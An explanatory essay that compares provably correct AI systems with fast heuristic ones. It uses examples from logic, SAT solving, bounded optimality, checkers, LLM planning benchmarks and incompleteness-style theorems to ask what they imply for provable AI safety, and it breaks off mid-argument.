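# Whether fast, inconsistent AI systems outperform provably correct ones, and what follows for provable safety

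## What separates a system that proves from a system that guesses?

A proof-based artificial intelligence (AI) system asserts or does only what it can derive by valid rules from stated premises. One example is a program that proves theorems from axioms. A heuristic system, which includes the chatbots now in wide use, answers by rules of thumb or learned habits that usually work but carry no guarantee. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, argued from the late 1950s that logic was the path to human-level machines, a claim that many AI researchers reject. The disagreement matters for provable safety, the aim of proving, under stated assumptions, that an AI system will not cause specified harms.

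The comparison matters for safety because AI developers compete. If provable systems are much weaker or much slower to build, competitors will probably build unprovable ones first. Fox and Sotala made this argument in *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan* (2013) against the Singularity Institute's hope of a provably friendly AI.

### A door that is both locked and open

Suppose a robot carries parcels through an office building at night. Its memory holds three sentences: all doors on corridor A are locked at night, door 4 is on corridor A, and door 4 is open tonight. A cleaner may have propped the door open and a sensor reported it. Its memory also holds the rule that an open door is not locked.

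Suppose this robot runs on classical logic, the standard logic of modern textbooks. It can draw only the conclusions that inference rules permit. Each rule permits a step from sentences of one form to a sentence of another, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Classical Logic* (2000) sets out a small number of rules that suffice for the whole system. The robot needs two of them here. With the rule for "all", it can go from "all doors on corridor A are locked tonight" to "if door 4 is on corridor A, then door 4 is locked tonight". With modus ponens, it can infer Q from "if P then Q" and P. Since door 4 is on corridor A, the robot can conclude that door 4 is locked tonight.

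An equally short derivation starts from the sensor report. Door 4 is open, and an open door is not locked, so door 4 is not locked. Neither derivation contains a mistake, but together they give the robot a contradiction. In classical logic anything follows from a contradiction, so the same rules would let the robot derive that the lift is on fire. It can also prove both that the parcel can go through door 4 and that it can't.

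A second robot stores no sentences about doors. It goes to the nearest door on its way, pushes the handle, and walks through if the door opens. Otherwise it moves on to the next one. It gets through door 4 in seconds. But on a night when all twenty doors are locked, it pushes all twenty handles and sets off any alarm connected to them. It would also walk through a door forced by a burglar as readily as one propped open by a cleaner. This habit works in a building where most doors open and a wrong push does little harm, but nothing in the robot guarantees that it is in such a building.

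Logicians working in AI recognized the problem with exceptions decades ago. Classical logic is monotonic, meaning that adding a premise never removes a conclusion, so telling the logical robot that door 4 is open cannot make it drop the conclusion that door 4 is locked. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic-Based Artificial Intelligence* (2003) traces the development of nonmonotonic logics, which fix this by letting new information cancel old conclusions. The robot's general sentence becomes a default (doors on corridor A are locked at night unless there is reason to think otherwise), and the sensor report overrides it for door 4. Jon Doyle's 1979 truth maintenance system supported this kind of revision by recording which beliefs depended on which others, so that a program could find and withdraw any that had lost their support.

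A conclusion that rests on a default can be false even when every premise is true, which cannot happen in a classical proof. McCarthy's 1959 example was getting to the airport, where the solution looks like a proof that certain actions will get a person there. A mathematical proof has to cover every contingency, but nobody planning a trip to the airport allows for a meteor strike, and most people ignore the chance of a road accident.

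### What the words mean

Belief is the hardest of the basic terms to apply to a machine. In *Belief* (Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, 2025), Mandelbaum and Ballarini define it as the attitude people have when they regard something as true. They add that beliefs guide action and serve as fixed points in reasoning, so someone who believes that it is raining treats this as true wherever it is relevant.

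Philosophers disagree about what it takes to have a belief. One view is that a belief is a stored representation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) illustrates this with an imagined robot that stores a machine-language sentence meaning "the chemical formula for water is H2O" and retrieves it when asked what water is made of. The other view is that to believe something is to be disposed to act as though it were true, whatever the inner machinery. The first delivery robot has beliefs about doors on either view. The handle-pusher has them only on the second, and then only roughly, since it acts as though the next door might well open. The second view is more workable for systems that learned their behaviour from data, because nobody can point to a stored sentence in them.

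How a system stores its beliefs also affects how easily they come to conflict. When one sentence in a list changes, the others stay the same until something works out the consequences. When a mountain is moved on a map, every distance to it changes at the same moment. The delivery robot stored its beliefs as a list, and they came to conflict because it added a new sentence about door 4 without revising the old one about the corridor. A floor plan with one mark for each door could not have shown door 4 as both locked and open, although two separate floor plans could have disagreed.

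A system is consistent if no two of its beliefs contradict each other, including the beliefs it can derive. No two of the robot's three original sentences contradict each other, but a contradiction appears once the robot concludes that door 4 is locked.

Many systems represent their beliefs as probabilities. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on logic in AI, by the end of the 1980s fully probabilistic reasoning had become practical and clearly preferable to default rules in many applications. For probabilistic beliefs, the counterpart of consistency is coherence, which means that all the stated probabilities fit a single probability distribution. Suppose a robot gives a probability of 0.95 to "every door on corridor A is locked" and 0.80 to "door 4 is locked", while it is certain that door 4 is on the corridor. If every door is locked, then door 4 is locked, so the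 second probability cannot be lower than the first. The robot's beliefs are therefore incoherent.

An argument is valid if no interpretation of its terms makes all the premises true and the conclusion false. A system of rules is sound if it derives only valid conclusions, so it never derives a false conclusion from true premises. It is complete if it can derive every conclusion that validly follows. Classical logic has both properties. Either property is easy to achieve alone, since a program that never concludes anything is sound and a program that asserts every sentence is complete.

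Sound rules prevent errors in the steps of a derivation, but not in its premises. Each step in the robot's derivation that door 4 is locked was sound, but the door was open, so at least one premise was false.

A system that guesses uses heuristics, which are rules of thumb that usually work but carry no guarantee. Todd and Gigerenzer (2003) treat the mind as a toolbox of such rules and judge each by how well it fits the environment where a person uses it. One of their examples is inference from recognition, as when someone asked which of two foreign cities is larger picks the one whose name is familiar. Another is satisficing, which means checking options in turn and taking the first that is good enough, as the handle-pusher does with doors.

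An engineer could have written the handle-pusher's rule in a few lines of code. A learned habit is a way of responding that comes from training or experience, without anyone having written it down as a rule. Most learned habits in current AI are in neural networks. A neural network is a set of simple units, or nodes, that pass numerical signals to one another along connections whose adjustable strengths are called weights. Training adjusts the weights, using examples, until the network's outputs improve. A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text. Developers usually train it further to answer questions and follow instructions as a chatbot. A large model has many billions of weights, and no particular group of them need correspond to a sentence such as "door 4 is locked".

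### Three contrasts that arguments tend to merge

Arguments about proving and guessing usually compare a logic program with a neural network, which differ in three ways. The network guesses its conclusions while the program derives them, it may contradict itself while the program is meant to be consistent, and it learned from data while the program was written by hand. If the network does better, that result alone does not show which difference is responsible. Someone might conclude that inconsistency helps when the advantage came entirely from learning.

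The differences can come apart, as these cases show.

| System | Derived or guessed | Consistent or inconsistent | Written or learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theorem prover working from correct axioms | Derived | Consistent | Written |
| Database with clerks' errors and an inference program on top | Derived | Inconsistent | Written |
| Robot programmed to push each handle in turn | Guessed | Consistent | Written |
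| Small network that gives each door one probability of being open | Guessed | Consistent (coherent) | Learned |
| Language model that calls door 4 locked in one answer and open in the next | Guessed | Inconsistent | Learned |
| Planner that derives its plans from a model it learned | Derived | Either | Learned |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* (1996) describes a computer that stores a lot of information and draws inferences from it, where some entries conflict because an operator mistyped or two sources disagreed. The computer can follow the rules at every step and still hold contradictory information. Scientific theories can be inconsistent too. In Niels Bohr's theory of the atom, an electron circles the nucleus without giving off energy, but the theory also relied on Maxwell's equations, which require such an electron to radiate. Physicists still reasoned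 with the theory, and they did not infer whatever they pleased from it.

Calling a program "logical" doesn't settle whether it derives its conclusions or guesses them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on logic in AI points out that developers may describe a program as an implementation of a logical model even when it misses valid conclusions or reaches invalid ones. The delivery robot's default rules fall between proving and guessing, because the program follows exact rules but its conclusion still depends on the unproven assumption that nothing unusual has happened.

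The distinction between hand-written and learned systems concerns where their content came from, not whether their conclusions are proved. The earliest expert systems, programs meant to reproduce a specialist's judgement, consisted entirely of hand-written rules, many of which were the specialist's own unproved rules of thumb. Systems that learn their content but derive their conclusions by proof are rarer. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that learn to predict their surroundings while building a simplified symbolic version of what they have learned, on which a program can carry out proofs. The proposal is a research programme, not a finished system, but it draws on earlier work in which researchers learned such models and measured how far the simplified version departed from the original. Learned content need not be beyond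 proof, although in most systems that people use today it is.

### What a proof can be about

"Provably safe" is also ambiguous because a proof can be about different things. Suppose the delivery robot has a camera, a neural network that classifies doors as open or closed, and a program that chooses its route.

The smallest thing a system can prove is a single conclusion. The robot might prove that the route through door 4 leads to the mailroom, given the floor plan. Another program can check that proof line by line without knowing how the robot found it. The proof covers only this route and this floor plan, so a different route needs a new proof.

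A proof about the agent's decision rule covers more. The rule takes the robot's beliefs and goals and returns an action, and one might prove that it never returns an action the robot believes will hurt someone. That proof would cover every decision the robot makes with the rule, including a decision to rewrite its own program, if it can. The Singularity Institute wanted a theory of this type. According to Fox and Sotala, the theory was to include a decision theory that stays consistent when the agent reasons about itself, and as formal a description of human values as possible. But a proof about the rule doesn't show that the robot's beliefs are true. A robot that mistakes a sleeping guard for a heap of parcels could run him over while following the rule correctly.

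A proof about the network that reads the camera is a proof about a very large arithmetical function. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program or design meets a precisely stated requirement, called the specification. A specification for the door network might require that the output for a particular photograph of a closed door remain "closed" when the brightness of each pixel changes by up to two per cent, in any combination. That is a claim about pixels, whereas one would most like to prove that the network recognises closed doors. That claim cannot yet be stated precisely enough for a proof, because nobody has a formula that picks out all and only the images of closed doors.

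People outside the field probably take "provably safe" to mean that there is a proof about the system's effects on the world. Such a proof needs a world model, a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) gives the fullest statement of the idea. It calls for a world model, a safety specification and a verifier, which produces a quantitative guarantee that the system satisfies the specification with respect to the world model. For the robot, the guarantee might be that it will strike a person less than once in a million trips, provided that people in corridors move no faster than the model allows. The world model does not have to describe everything, only every future effect that is relevant to the specification. Where feasible, it should err on the side of caution by allowing for more outcomes than are likely to occur.

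The guarantee is then only as good as the model and its connection to the actual building. Yu (2026) surveys 163 works in *Towards Safe World Models* and warns against inferring safety from a model's predictive accuracy alone. Errors can enter through observations, memory, plan evaluation or the execution of an action, and they can persist through later updates. A robot whose model predicts people's movements almost perfectly may still hit someone because its memory places it on the wrong floor.

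## When does a fast guess beat a correct derivation?

A system that derives its answers can do worse than one that guesses, because the derivation can take too long. The delivery robot had only a few sentences about door 4 to reason with, so it could finish almost at once. But the amount of reasoning required can grow very quickly as a system gains beliefs.

### Why exact reasoning is slow

The most direct test of whether a set of beliefs is consistent is a truth table, which has one row for each combination of true and false for the basic facts the beliefs are about. The beliefs are consistent if at least one row makes all of them true. For door 4 there are two basic facts, whether it is open and whether it is locked, so the table has four rows. The robot believes that the door is open, that it is locked, and that an open door is not locked. The beliefs are inconsistent because only one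 row has the door both open and locked, and that row makes the third belief false.

Each further fact doubles the table, so n facts take 2^n rows. The twenty doors on corridor A, each either open or shut, give about a million rows, which a laptop can check in seconds. *Undebuggability and Cognitive Science* (Cherniak, 1988) considers 138 independent propositions, which need about 3.5 × 10^41 rows. A computer that checked 10^18 rows a second would take about 10^16 years, roughly 800,000 times the age of the universe. Cherniak imagined a still faster machine that checks a row in the time light takes to cross a proton. If that machine had started at the big bang, it would not have finished yet. Faster hardware hardly helps, because doubling a computer's speed lets it handle only one more proposition in the same time.

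An adult believes far more than 138 things. Cherniak added up vocabulary, general knowledge, personal memories and goals, and roughly estimated the total at 2.3 million items. He concluded that any program approximating the whole human mind would have to be "quick-and-dirty", meaning fast enough to run but formally incorrect or incomplete.

A cleverer method might skip most of the truth table's rows, though. The satisfiability problem, or SAT, is the search for a row that makes every sentence true. A fast method for SAT would determine both whether sentences are consistent and whether a conclusion follows from its premises, at least for sentences built from basic facts with "and", "or" and "not". This is because a conclusion follows exactly when the premises and the denial of the conclusion cannot all be true together.

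SAT belongs to NP, the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, even if finding one is hard. "Quickly" means in polynomial time, where the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. For 138 propositions, the third power is about 2.6 million, far less than the 3.5 × 10^41 ways to assign them true or false. In the early 1970s, Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin showed that SAT is NP-complete, which means that it is in NP and a computer can quickly translate every other problem in NP into it. A polynomial-time method for SAT would therefore give one for every problem in NP.

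Nobody has found such a method, and most researchers doubt that one exists. They conjecture, but have not proved, that P, the class of problems that computers can solve in polynomial time, is smaller than NP. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* notes that many regard this as the most fundamental conjecture in theoretical computer science.

Even so, engineers solve enormous SAT problems every day. *The Silent (R)evolution of SAT* (Fichte, Le Berre and colleagues, 2023) dates the breakthrough to around 2000. According to Fichte's *Modern SAT Solving*, the largest problems at the first solver competition, in 1991, had 215 variables, and solvers now handle up to 15 or 20 million. Even the 1991 problems were far too large for a truth table, which would need about 5 × 10^64 rows for 215 variables.

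Solvers manage this by ruling out rows in bulk. A typical solver tries a value for one variable and works out which other values that choice forces. If it reaches a contradiction, it records the combination responsible and never tries it again. Suppose a robot has 138 facts to deal with, including whether door 4 is open and whether it is locked. Once the solver has recorded that the door cannot be both, it can discard a quarter of the table, about 9 × 10^40 rows, in one step.

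So Cherniak's number measures how long a bad method takes, and it doesn't show that a machine with 138 beliefs, or a million, would lack the time to check them. But the solvers aren't guaranteed to be fast. Complexity Explorer's *Introduction to Computation Theory* explains that SAT solvers are often highly efficient in practice, even though mathematicians have proved that they are not efficient on every input. Someone with a new problem and ten seconds to solve it usually has to run the solver to find out whether it will finish in time. The solvers' successes also come largely from fields such as chip design, where people have already written the problem out in exact form.

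A fast heuristic for an intractable function gives wrong answers on some inputs. van Rooij, Wright and Wareham (2010) make this point about cognitive science in *Intractability and the use of heuristics in psychological explanations*. Researchers there often describe a mental ability as the computing of some function, discover that the function is intractable, and then say that the mind computes it with heuristics. But if no fast procedure computes the function, a fast heuristic doesn't either. It computes a different function that agrees with the original some of the time. Whether the speed is worth the errors depends on the deadline and on the consequences of a wrong answer.

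### The best program for a given machine

When a machine can't compute the exactly right action in time, its designer still needs a goal to design for. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) begins with perfect rationality, which means taking the action with the highest expected value at every instant. No real machine can do this outside trivial environments, because computing which action to take requires time. AI researchers had mostly settled for programs that eventually return the action that would have been right when they started computing. A chess program of this type will choose the right move but may take 10^50 times too long and lose on time.

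Russell and Subramanian instead propose bounded optimality. An agent is bounded-optimal if it runs the best program that its machine can run. Let V(l, M, E) be the expected value of running program l on machine M in a set of environments E, with each environment weighted by its probability. The bounded-optimal program is the l that maximizes V(l, M, E). Slow thinking needs no separate penalty, because the environment keeps changing while the program runs and V includes the consequences. At least one bounded-optimal program always exists, because a given machine can run only a finite number of programs, but finding one may be very hard.

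One example is a machine that reads handwritten addresses and sends each letter to a bin. If it has neither sorted nor rejected a letter when the next one arrives, it jams. Its program can choose among several decision procedures, each with a running time and a quality, which is the average reward for acting on its answer. When the deadline is known, the best program runs only the highest-quality procedure that finishes in time. If there is no deadline but the reward falls by a fixed amount every second, the best program runs the procedure whose quality is highest after subtracting the reward lost while it runs.

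An uncertain deadline can make the most accurate procedure a poor choice. Russell and Subramanian consider procedures with qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 that take 2, 5 and 7 seconds, with a deadline that is equally likely to fall at any moment in the next ten seconds. The 7-second procedure would be the best of the three if 7 seconds were guaranteed, but it finishes in time with probability 0.3, so running it alone gives an expected quality of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The 5-second procedure finishes in time with probability 0.5, which gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Running all three in sequence, fastest first, also gives 0.25. Half the time the deadline falls between 2 and 7 seconds, when only the 0.2 answer is ready, and 30% of the time it falls after 7 seconds, when the 0.5 answer is ready. The slowest procedure never contributes to this sequence because it would finish at 14 seconds, after the latest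 possible deadline.

A search for a proof differs from these procedures because its running time varies from case to case. Suppose a system must answer yes-or-no questions by a deadline. An exact method finishes in a fraction f of cases and is then always right. In the remaining cases it flips a coin. Its overall accuracy is f + (1 − f)/2. A heuristic that always finishes is right 85% of the time, so the exact method does better only if

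f + (1 − f)/2 > 0.85, which means f > 0.7.

Suppose an exact method is right whenever it finishes and half the time when it doesn't. If it finishes in 60% of cases, it is right 80% of the time overall, and if it finishes in 90%, it is right 95% of the time. A heuristic with accuracy between 80% and 95% therefore beats the first but not the second. In general, the exact method beats a heuristic with accuracy h only if the fraction of cases it finishes is greater than 2h − 1. To beat a heuristic that is right 95% of the time, it has to finish in more than 90% of cases.

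The coin flip is a harsh assumption. If there is time to run both methods, the system can use the exact answer when it arrives and the heuristic's answer otherwise. It is then right whenever the exact method finishes and as accurate as the heuristic in the remaining cases, so it can't do worse than the heuristic alone. The exact method does harm only if it takes computing time that the heuristic needed, or if building it took money that would have bought a better heuristic.

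### The Logic Theorist and a complete procedure

In 1956 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon introduced the Logic Theorist, a program that looked for proofs using rules of thumb about which steps to try. The proofs it found were valid, but it wasn't guaranteed to find one. They gave it the first 52 theorems of *Principia Mathematica*, Whitehead and Russell's attempt to derive mathematics from logic, and it proved 38. Most of the 14 failures came when it ran out of time or memory. At least one of the 14 was a theorem the program could never have proved.

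The logician Hao Wang wrote a competing program in the summer of 1958. For any sentence of this part of logic it printed either a proof or a disproof. Wang reported the results in *Toward Mechanical Mathematics* (1960). His program works backwards from the theorem. It writes a claim with an arrow, which means that if everything on the left is true then at least one thing on the right is true, and it removes one logical word at a time. The theorem numbered 2.45 says that if it is false that P or Q, then P is false. P might be "door 4 is open" and Q "door 5 is open". The program starts from "not (P or Q) → not P" and takes three steps:

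1. → not P, (P or Q)
2. P → (P or Q)
3. P → P, Q

Moving a sentence across the arrow adds or removes a "not". The last line contains only basic sentences, and P appears on both sides, so the claim must hold. The search always ends because every step removes a logical word. If some final line has no sentence that appears on both sides of the arrow, that line gives a counterexample.

Wang's program proved all 52 theorems in less than five minutes, most of it spent reading cards and printing. It proved theorem 2.45 in about 3 seconds, compared with 12 minutes for the Logic Theorist. It also took about 6 seconds to prove theorem 2.31, which the Logic Theorist had failed to prove in 23 minutes. Newell, Shaw and Simon had dismissed automatic procedures, arguing that one such procedure would take thousands of years to prove theorem 2.45. Wang replied that they had picked a particularly inefficient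 one.

The times are hard to compare because the programs ran on different computers, and Wang expected readers to call the comparison unfair. In *Has Principia Mathematica been formally verified?* (2011), a mailing-list discussion, one contributor pointed out that Newell and Simon wanted to know how people solve such problems, while Wang wanted to know how to find proofs. Still, Wang's program was clearly better at proving these theorems. The theorems are small, though. Number 2.45 has two basic sentences, so even a truth table would need only four rows, and a shortcut could save little work.

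Wang still thought heuristics were worth considering where no efficient general procedure exists, as in number theory. The running times leave out the work of stating the problem. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Mathematician Cites Limits of Computers* (July 1960), a later IBM machine solved 376 *Principia* theorems in nine minutes, after Wang had spent seven hours putting them into code.

### Checkers

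Checkers (draughts) has rules as exact as those of logic, but with 5 × 10^20 possible positions it is far larger than Wang's problems. In this game the heuristic program came first. Chinook, which began as a University of Alberta project in 1989, used a formula to estimate which player stood better and looked ahead as far as time allowed. It narrowly lost the 1992 world championship match to Marion Tinsley, who had lost only three games between 1950 and 1991. It became champion in 1994, after Tinsley withdrew from the rematch because of illness. By 1996 it was much stronger than any human player.

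The proof took until 2007, when Schaeffer, Burch, Björnsson and colleagues announced in *Checkers Is Solved* that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. They had worked backwards from the end of the game to find the exact result of all 39 trillion positions with ten or fewer pieces. Then they searched forwards from the start until every line needed for the proof reached one of those positions. They used dozens of computers over those years, with more than 200 processors running at the busiest point.

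The forward search covered roughly 10^14 positions, about one for every five million that exist. It could be so small because a proof often doesn't need a position's exact value. For example, after Black's opening move 9–13, one White reply leads to a proven draw. To prove that the opening is a draw, the program only had to show that none of White's six other replies wins for White. It didn't have to determine whether those replies draw or lose.

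Schaeffer and colleagues also used Chinook's guesses to guide the proof. The program first treated positions with high enough heuristic scores as wins and those with low enough scores as losses. After completing an outline of the proof on that assumption, it made the thresholds stricter and repeated the work until only proven results counted. Wrong guesses could therefore waste effort without making the proof wrong.

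A player who wanted to beat people at checkers in 1996 didn't need the proof, which came eleven years later. The proof established that a program can play without ever losing, which no number of Chinook's victories could show. It doesn't replace all of Chinook's skill, because it shows how to secure a draw but may not show how to win if the opponent makes a losing mistake. Chess has many more positions, somewhere between 10^40 and 10^50, and nobody has solved it, although computers have long beaten the best human players.

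### Language models against planners

A classical planner searches for a sequence of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal. It works from a formal description of what each action requires and changes. If a truck in Paris has to deliver a parcel to London, for example, the description states that driving requires a connection between two cities and changes the truck's location. A sound planner never returns an invalid plan, though it may run out of time before it finds a valid one. A language model that writes a plan from the same description can return an invalid one.

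The conclusion of several early studies that language models could not plan quickly became outdated. As late as July 2025, *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* (2025) compared nine models with Fast Downward, a standard planner, and found that even the best did not plan robustly. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025), whose latest version covers models from 2026, compared models with planners on 360 new tasks in eight areas taken from an international planning competition. The models had no outside tools, and each planner had 30 minutes per task. Any valid plan counted, however long, and an independent program called VAL checked the models' plans.

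GPT-3.5 solved none of the tasks, GPT-4.1 solved 20 and GPT-5 solved 205. LAMA, the planner earlier studies most often used for comparison, solved 204. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, solved 245, while the best planner, Scorpion Maidu, solved 234. The last column below shows Gemini's results after the researchers replaced every meaningful name in the tasks with a random string, which does not affect planners.

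| Area (45 tasks each) | Scorpion Maidu | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, random names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld (stacking blocks) | 29 | 34 | 31 |
| Childsnack (preparing and serving sandwiches) | 23 | 44 | 40 |
| Floortile (painting floor tiles) | 21 | 25 | 18 |
| Miconic (running a lift) | 45 | 36 | 35 |
| Rovers (planetary exploration) | 31 | 16 | 15 |
| Sokoban (pushing boxes) | 22 | 15 | 14 |
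| Spanner (collecting tools and tightening nuts) | 30 | 45 | 44 |
| Transport (delivering packages) | 33 | 30 | 34 |
| All 360 tasks | 234 | 245 | 231 |

The model's overall lead is small. Someone who knew in advance which of the study's three planners was best in each area could have solved 253 tasks with them. But the improvement since GPT-3.5 is very large, and memory of familiar puzzles doesn't account for it. In its written reasoning, Gemini often recognised four of the areas, including Sokoban, even under random names. In the four it never recognised, it solved only seven fewer tasks in total when the names changed.

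Some of the models' plans had more than 200 steps. A system that got each step right 99% of the time, with independent errors, would complete a 200-step plan correctly only about 13% of the time. So the models either made errors on far fewer than 1% of steps or caught many of their errors before giving a final answer.

The contest also casts doubt on the idea that guessing wins because it is quick. The planners typically solved tasks within seconds on a single processor core, while the models needed large clusters of specialised chips and far more energy. Corrêa and colleagues report that the models did especially well in areas with repetitive patterns of action. In Blocksworld, Gemini often put every block on the table and then built the required towers from scratch. This method needs almost no search, so it still works with hundreds of blocks, but the plans can be longer than necessary.

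The scoring rules suited this approach because a long plan counted as much as a short one. Corrêa and colleagues judge that classical planners still have a decisive advantage when the task is to find a shortest plan. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) accepts that leading models now match LAMA on standard tests and examines how close their plans come to the shortest possible.

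Invalid plans also counted only as missed tasks, because VAL detected them. A company that sent the plans straight to its trucks would have had to pay for the mistakes.

### Which tasks favour which method

Exact methods work well when they can finish before the deadline, but the number of facts involved doesn't reliably predict whether they will. A SAT solver may handle a million variables from a chip design but fail on a much smaller problem that has no structure to exploit. Researchers could solve checkers exactly because forced captures soon reduce the game to positions with few pieces, which they had already solved. When a problem is too large to search and has no such shortcut, a heuristic may be the only way to get an answer in time.

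All three contests gave both sides a complete set of rules, and that favours the exact method. A planner can do nothing until someone has written down what every action requires and changes. Outside games and formal logic such a description is often missing or wrong, like the office robot's rule about corridor A, and more time to reason does not correct it. Corrêa and colleagues count the ability to work from ordinary language and incomplete descriptions among the strengths of language models. (Some limits on exact reasoning would remain even with complete rules and unlimited time, but they are a separate matter from speed.)

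The penalty for a wrong answer can determine which method is better. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, no answer earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses c points. An exact method that finishes in a fraction f of cases, and gives no answer in the rest, earns f on average. A heuristic that is right 85% of the time and wrong otherwise earns 0.85 − 0.15c. If c is 1, the heuristic earns 0.70, so the exact method has to finish in more than 70% of cases to beat it. If c is 5, the heuristic earns only 0.10, and an exact method that finishes in one case in five is already better. If c is above about 5.7, giving no answer is better than using the heuristic.

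That calculation depends on there being no harm in giving no answer. A parcel robot can stand still in a corridor while it works out whether a door is safe to open, and the parcel just arrives late. The pilot of an aircraft with a failing engine can't wait, so a good guess now may be safer than a proof in ten minutes, even though a wrong guess could be fatal.

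## Can a system that is never wrong match human reasoning?

A system that asserts only what it can prove would leave some questions unanswered even with complete rules and unlimited time. Alan Turing discussed what this means for intelligent machines in *Lecture to L.M.S. Feb. 20 1947*, a talk to the London Mathematical Society about the Automatic Computing Engine, a computer he was designing. Turing (1947) concluded that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent".

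Turing was answering an objection to the idea of an intelligent machine. Mathematicians had proved that, for certain systems of logic, no machine can correctly sort every formula into provable and unprovable. A machine that never gives a wrong answer must therefore sometimes give none. According to the objection, a human mathematician would look for new methods of proof and eventually settle any formula. Turing thought the comparison unfair, because mathematicians blunder when they try new methods, and other people overlook the blunders and give them another chance. A machine could also answer every time if its users accepted an occasional wrong answer. Turing argued that the theorems put no limit on the intelligence of a machine that makes mistakes. He did not claim that mistakes make a machine more intelligent.

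A program halts if it eventually stops instead of running forever. Turing's best-known theorem, published in 1937, shows that no program can determine, for every program, whether it halts. A program that checks others for halting must therefore give a wrong answer or no answer about some of them. The theorem doesn't show how many there are, or whether they include any program that a person would want to check.

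### Powerful predictors that nobody can certify

Turing wanted a machine that could learn from experience. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), the computer scientist Shane Legg proved a limit on what mathematicians can establish about such machines. He studied predictors, programs that read the start of a sequence of 0s and 1s and guess the next digit. A predictor learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. Legg assumed that predictors had unlimited time, memory and data.

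Legg measured the complexity of a sequence by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it. The endless sequence 010101... has a very low complexity because a tiny program can print it. Legg then defined P_n as the class of predictors that learn every sequence whose complexity is at most n. The larger n is, the more powerful a predictor must be to belong to P_n.

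No predictor learns every sequence that a program can print. For any predictor p, a program can run p, print the opposite of its guess, and repeat, so that p is wrong every time. This program consists of p and a few extra instructions, so the sequence it prints is at most slightly more complex than p. A predictor in P_n must therefore have a complexity of roughly n or more. If it were much simpler, the sequence that defeats it would have a complexity below n, and the predictor would have to learn it.

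Predictors in P_n exist, and some have complexity only slightly above n. Legg describes one that contains h, the number of programs of n bits or fewer that print forever. It runs all the programs of n bits or fewer in parallel and waits until h of them have printed enough digits. Then it copies the next digit from a program whose output matches the sequence so far.

Legg's Theorem 7.1 concerns formal systems, which are sets of axioms and rules whose proofs a computer can list. For any such system, there is a number m such that, for every n greater than m, the system can't prove of any particular predictor that it belongs to P_n, although infinitely many predictors do.

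The proof uses a hypothetical program that searches for such a predictor. The program goes through every proof in the formal system until it finds one showing that some predictor p is in P_n, then prints p. It is short because it needs only a description of the system, some fixed instructions and the number n. If n is a million, writing n down takes about 30 bits in Legg's encoding. Since the program prints p, the complexity of p can exceed the combined length of the description and instructions by only about 30 bits. But a member of P_n must have a complexity of about a million. These two claims contradict each other when n is large, so the search never finds a proof.

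Legg modeled this argument on Gregory Chaitin's proof of Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Chaitin's proof considers a short program that searches for a proof that some string of digits has a complexity above n, then prints the string. If the search succeeded, a short program would have printed a string that no short program can print, which is a contradiction. Legg could replace complexity with predictive power because powerful predictors have to be complex. He estimates that m is around 1,000 for reasonable choices of formal system and computer.

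Legg states the theorem for consistent systems, but his argument requires the system to be sound. A consistent system can still prove something false, so the search might output a simple program that is not a powerful predictor. This matters little to anyone who wants guarantees, since a proof from an unsound system would not guarantee that its conclusion is true.

The sequences that make the theorem true are very strange. Legg shows that one small, fixed predictor learns every sequence for which some program, from some point on, prints the first n digits in fewer than 2^n steps. For the first hundred digits, that allows about 10^30 steps, which would take a computer running 10^18 steps a second about 40,000 years. Sequences that require a complex predictor exceed even this limit, and Legg calls them practically impossible to compute. Weather records and English sentences presumably don't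 come from processes like that. The small predictor is useless in practice, though, because it has to run an enormous number of programs. A version of the complexity result also holds for computing time, so a predictor that learns every sequence computable within a given time per digit must take about that long per digit.

Legg concluded that the development of very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental. He extended this conclusion to agents that learn from rewards, since they must predict which actions will bring rewards. If he is right, developers will find the most capable systems by trial and error rather than by derivation. But the theorem concerns proofs that a predictor is powerful, and proving safety may not require proving anything about power. For example, someone could prove in a few lines that a predictor outputs only 0 or 1, however good its guesses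 are.

### A program that defies its checker

A more recent theorem, from *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025), addresses whether a system that is never wrong can match people. The paper considers systems that receive an instance of a task and either answer it or output "don't know", and it defines three properties.

A system is accurate if it never gives a wrong answer. It may decline to answer any number of questions, and it doesn't have to prove the answers it gives. If it makes random choices, every answer it has some chance of giving must be correct.

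A group of people trusts a system if everyone in the group assumes that it is accurate. The assumption can rest on a proof, on tests or on both. People may trust an inaccurate system, or not trust an accurate one because nobody has found a way to establish its accuracy.

A system is a human-level reasoning system if it has some chance of solving each instance for which a human has a provably correct solution. One instance that a person can easily solve and the system never can is enough to disqualify it.

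Panigrahy and Sharan prove that no system can have all three properties. The simplest version of their argument uses a system A that always finishes and makes no random choices. A must determine whether programs are well-behaved, meaning that they halt on every input. A program G can obtain its own code by a standard trick and run A on it. If A answers "well-behaved", G loops forever; otherwise, G halts immediately.

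If A answers "well-behaved", G runs forever and the answer is wrong, so an accurate A can't give it. But if A doesn't give that answer, G stops, which means G is well-behaved. Anyone who trusts A can follow this reasoning and conclude that G is well-behaved, but A can never give that answer.

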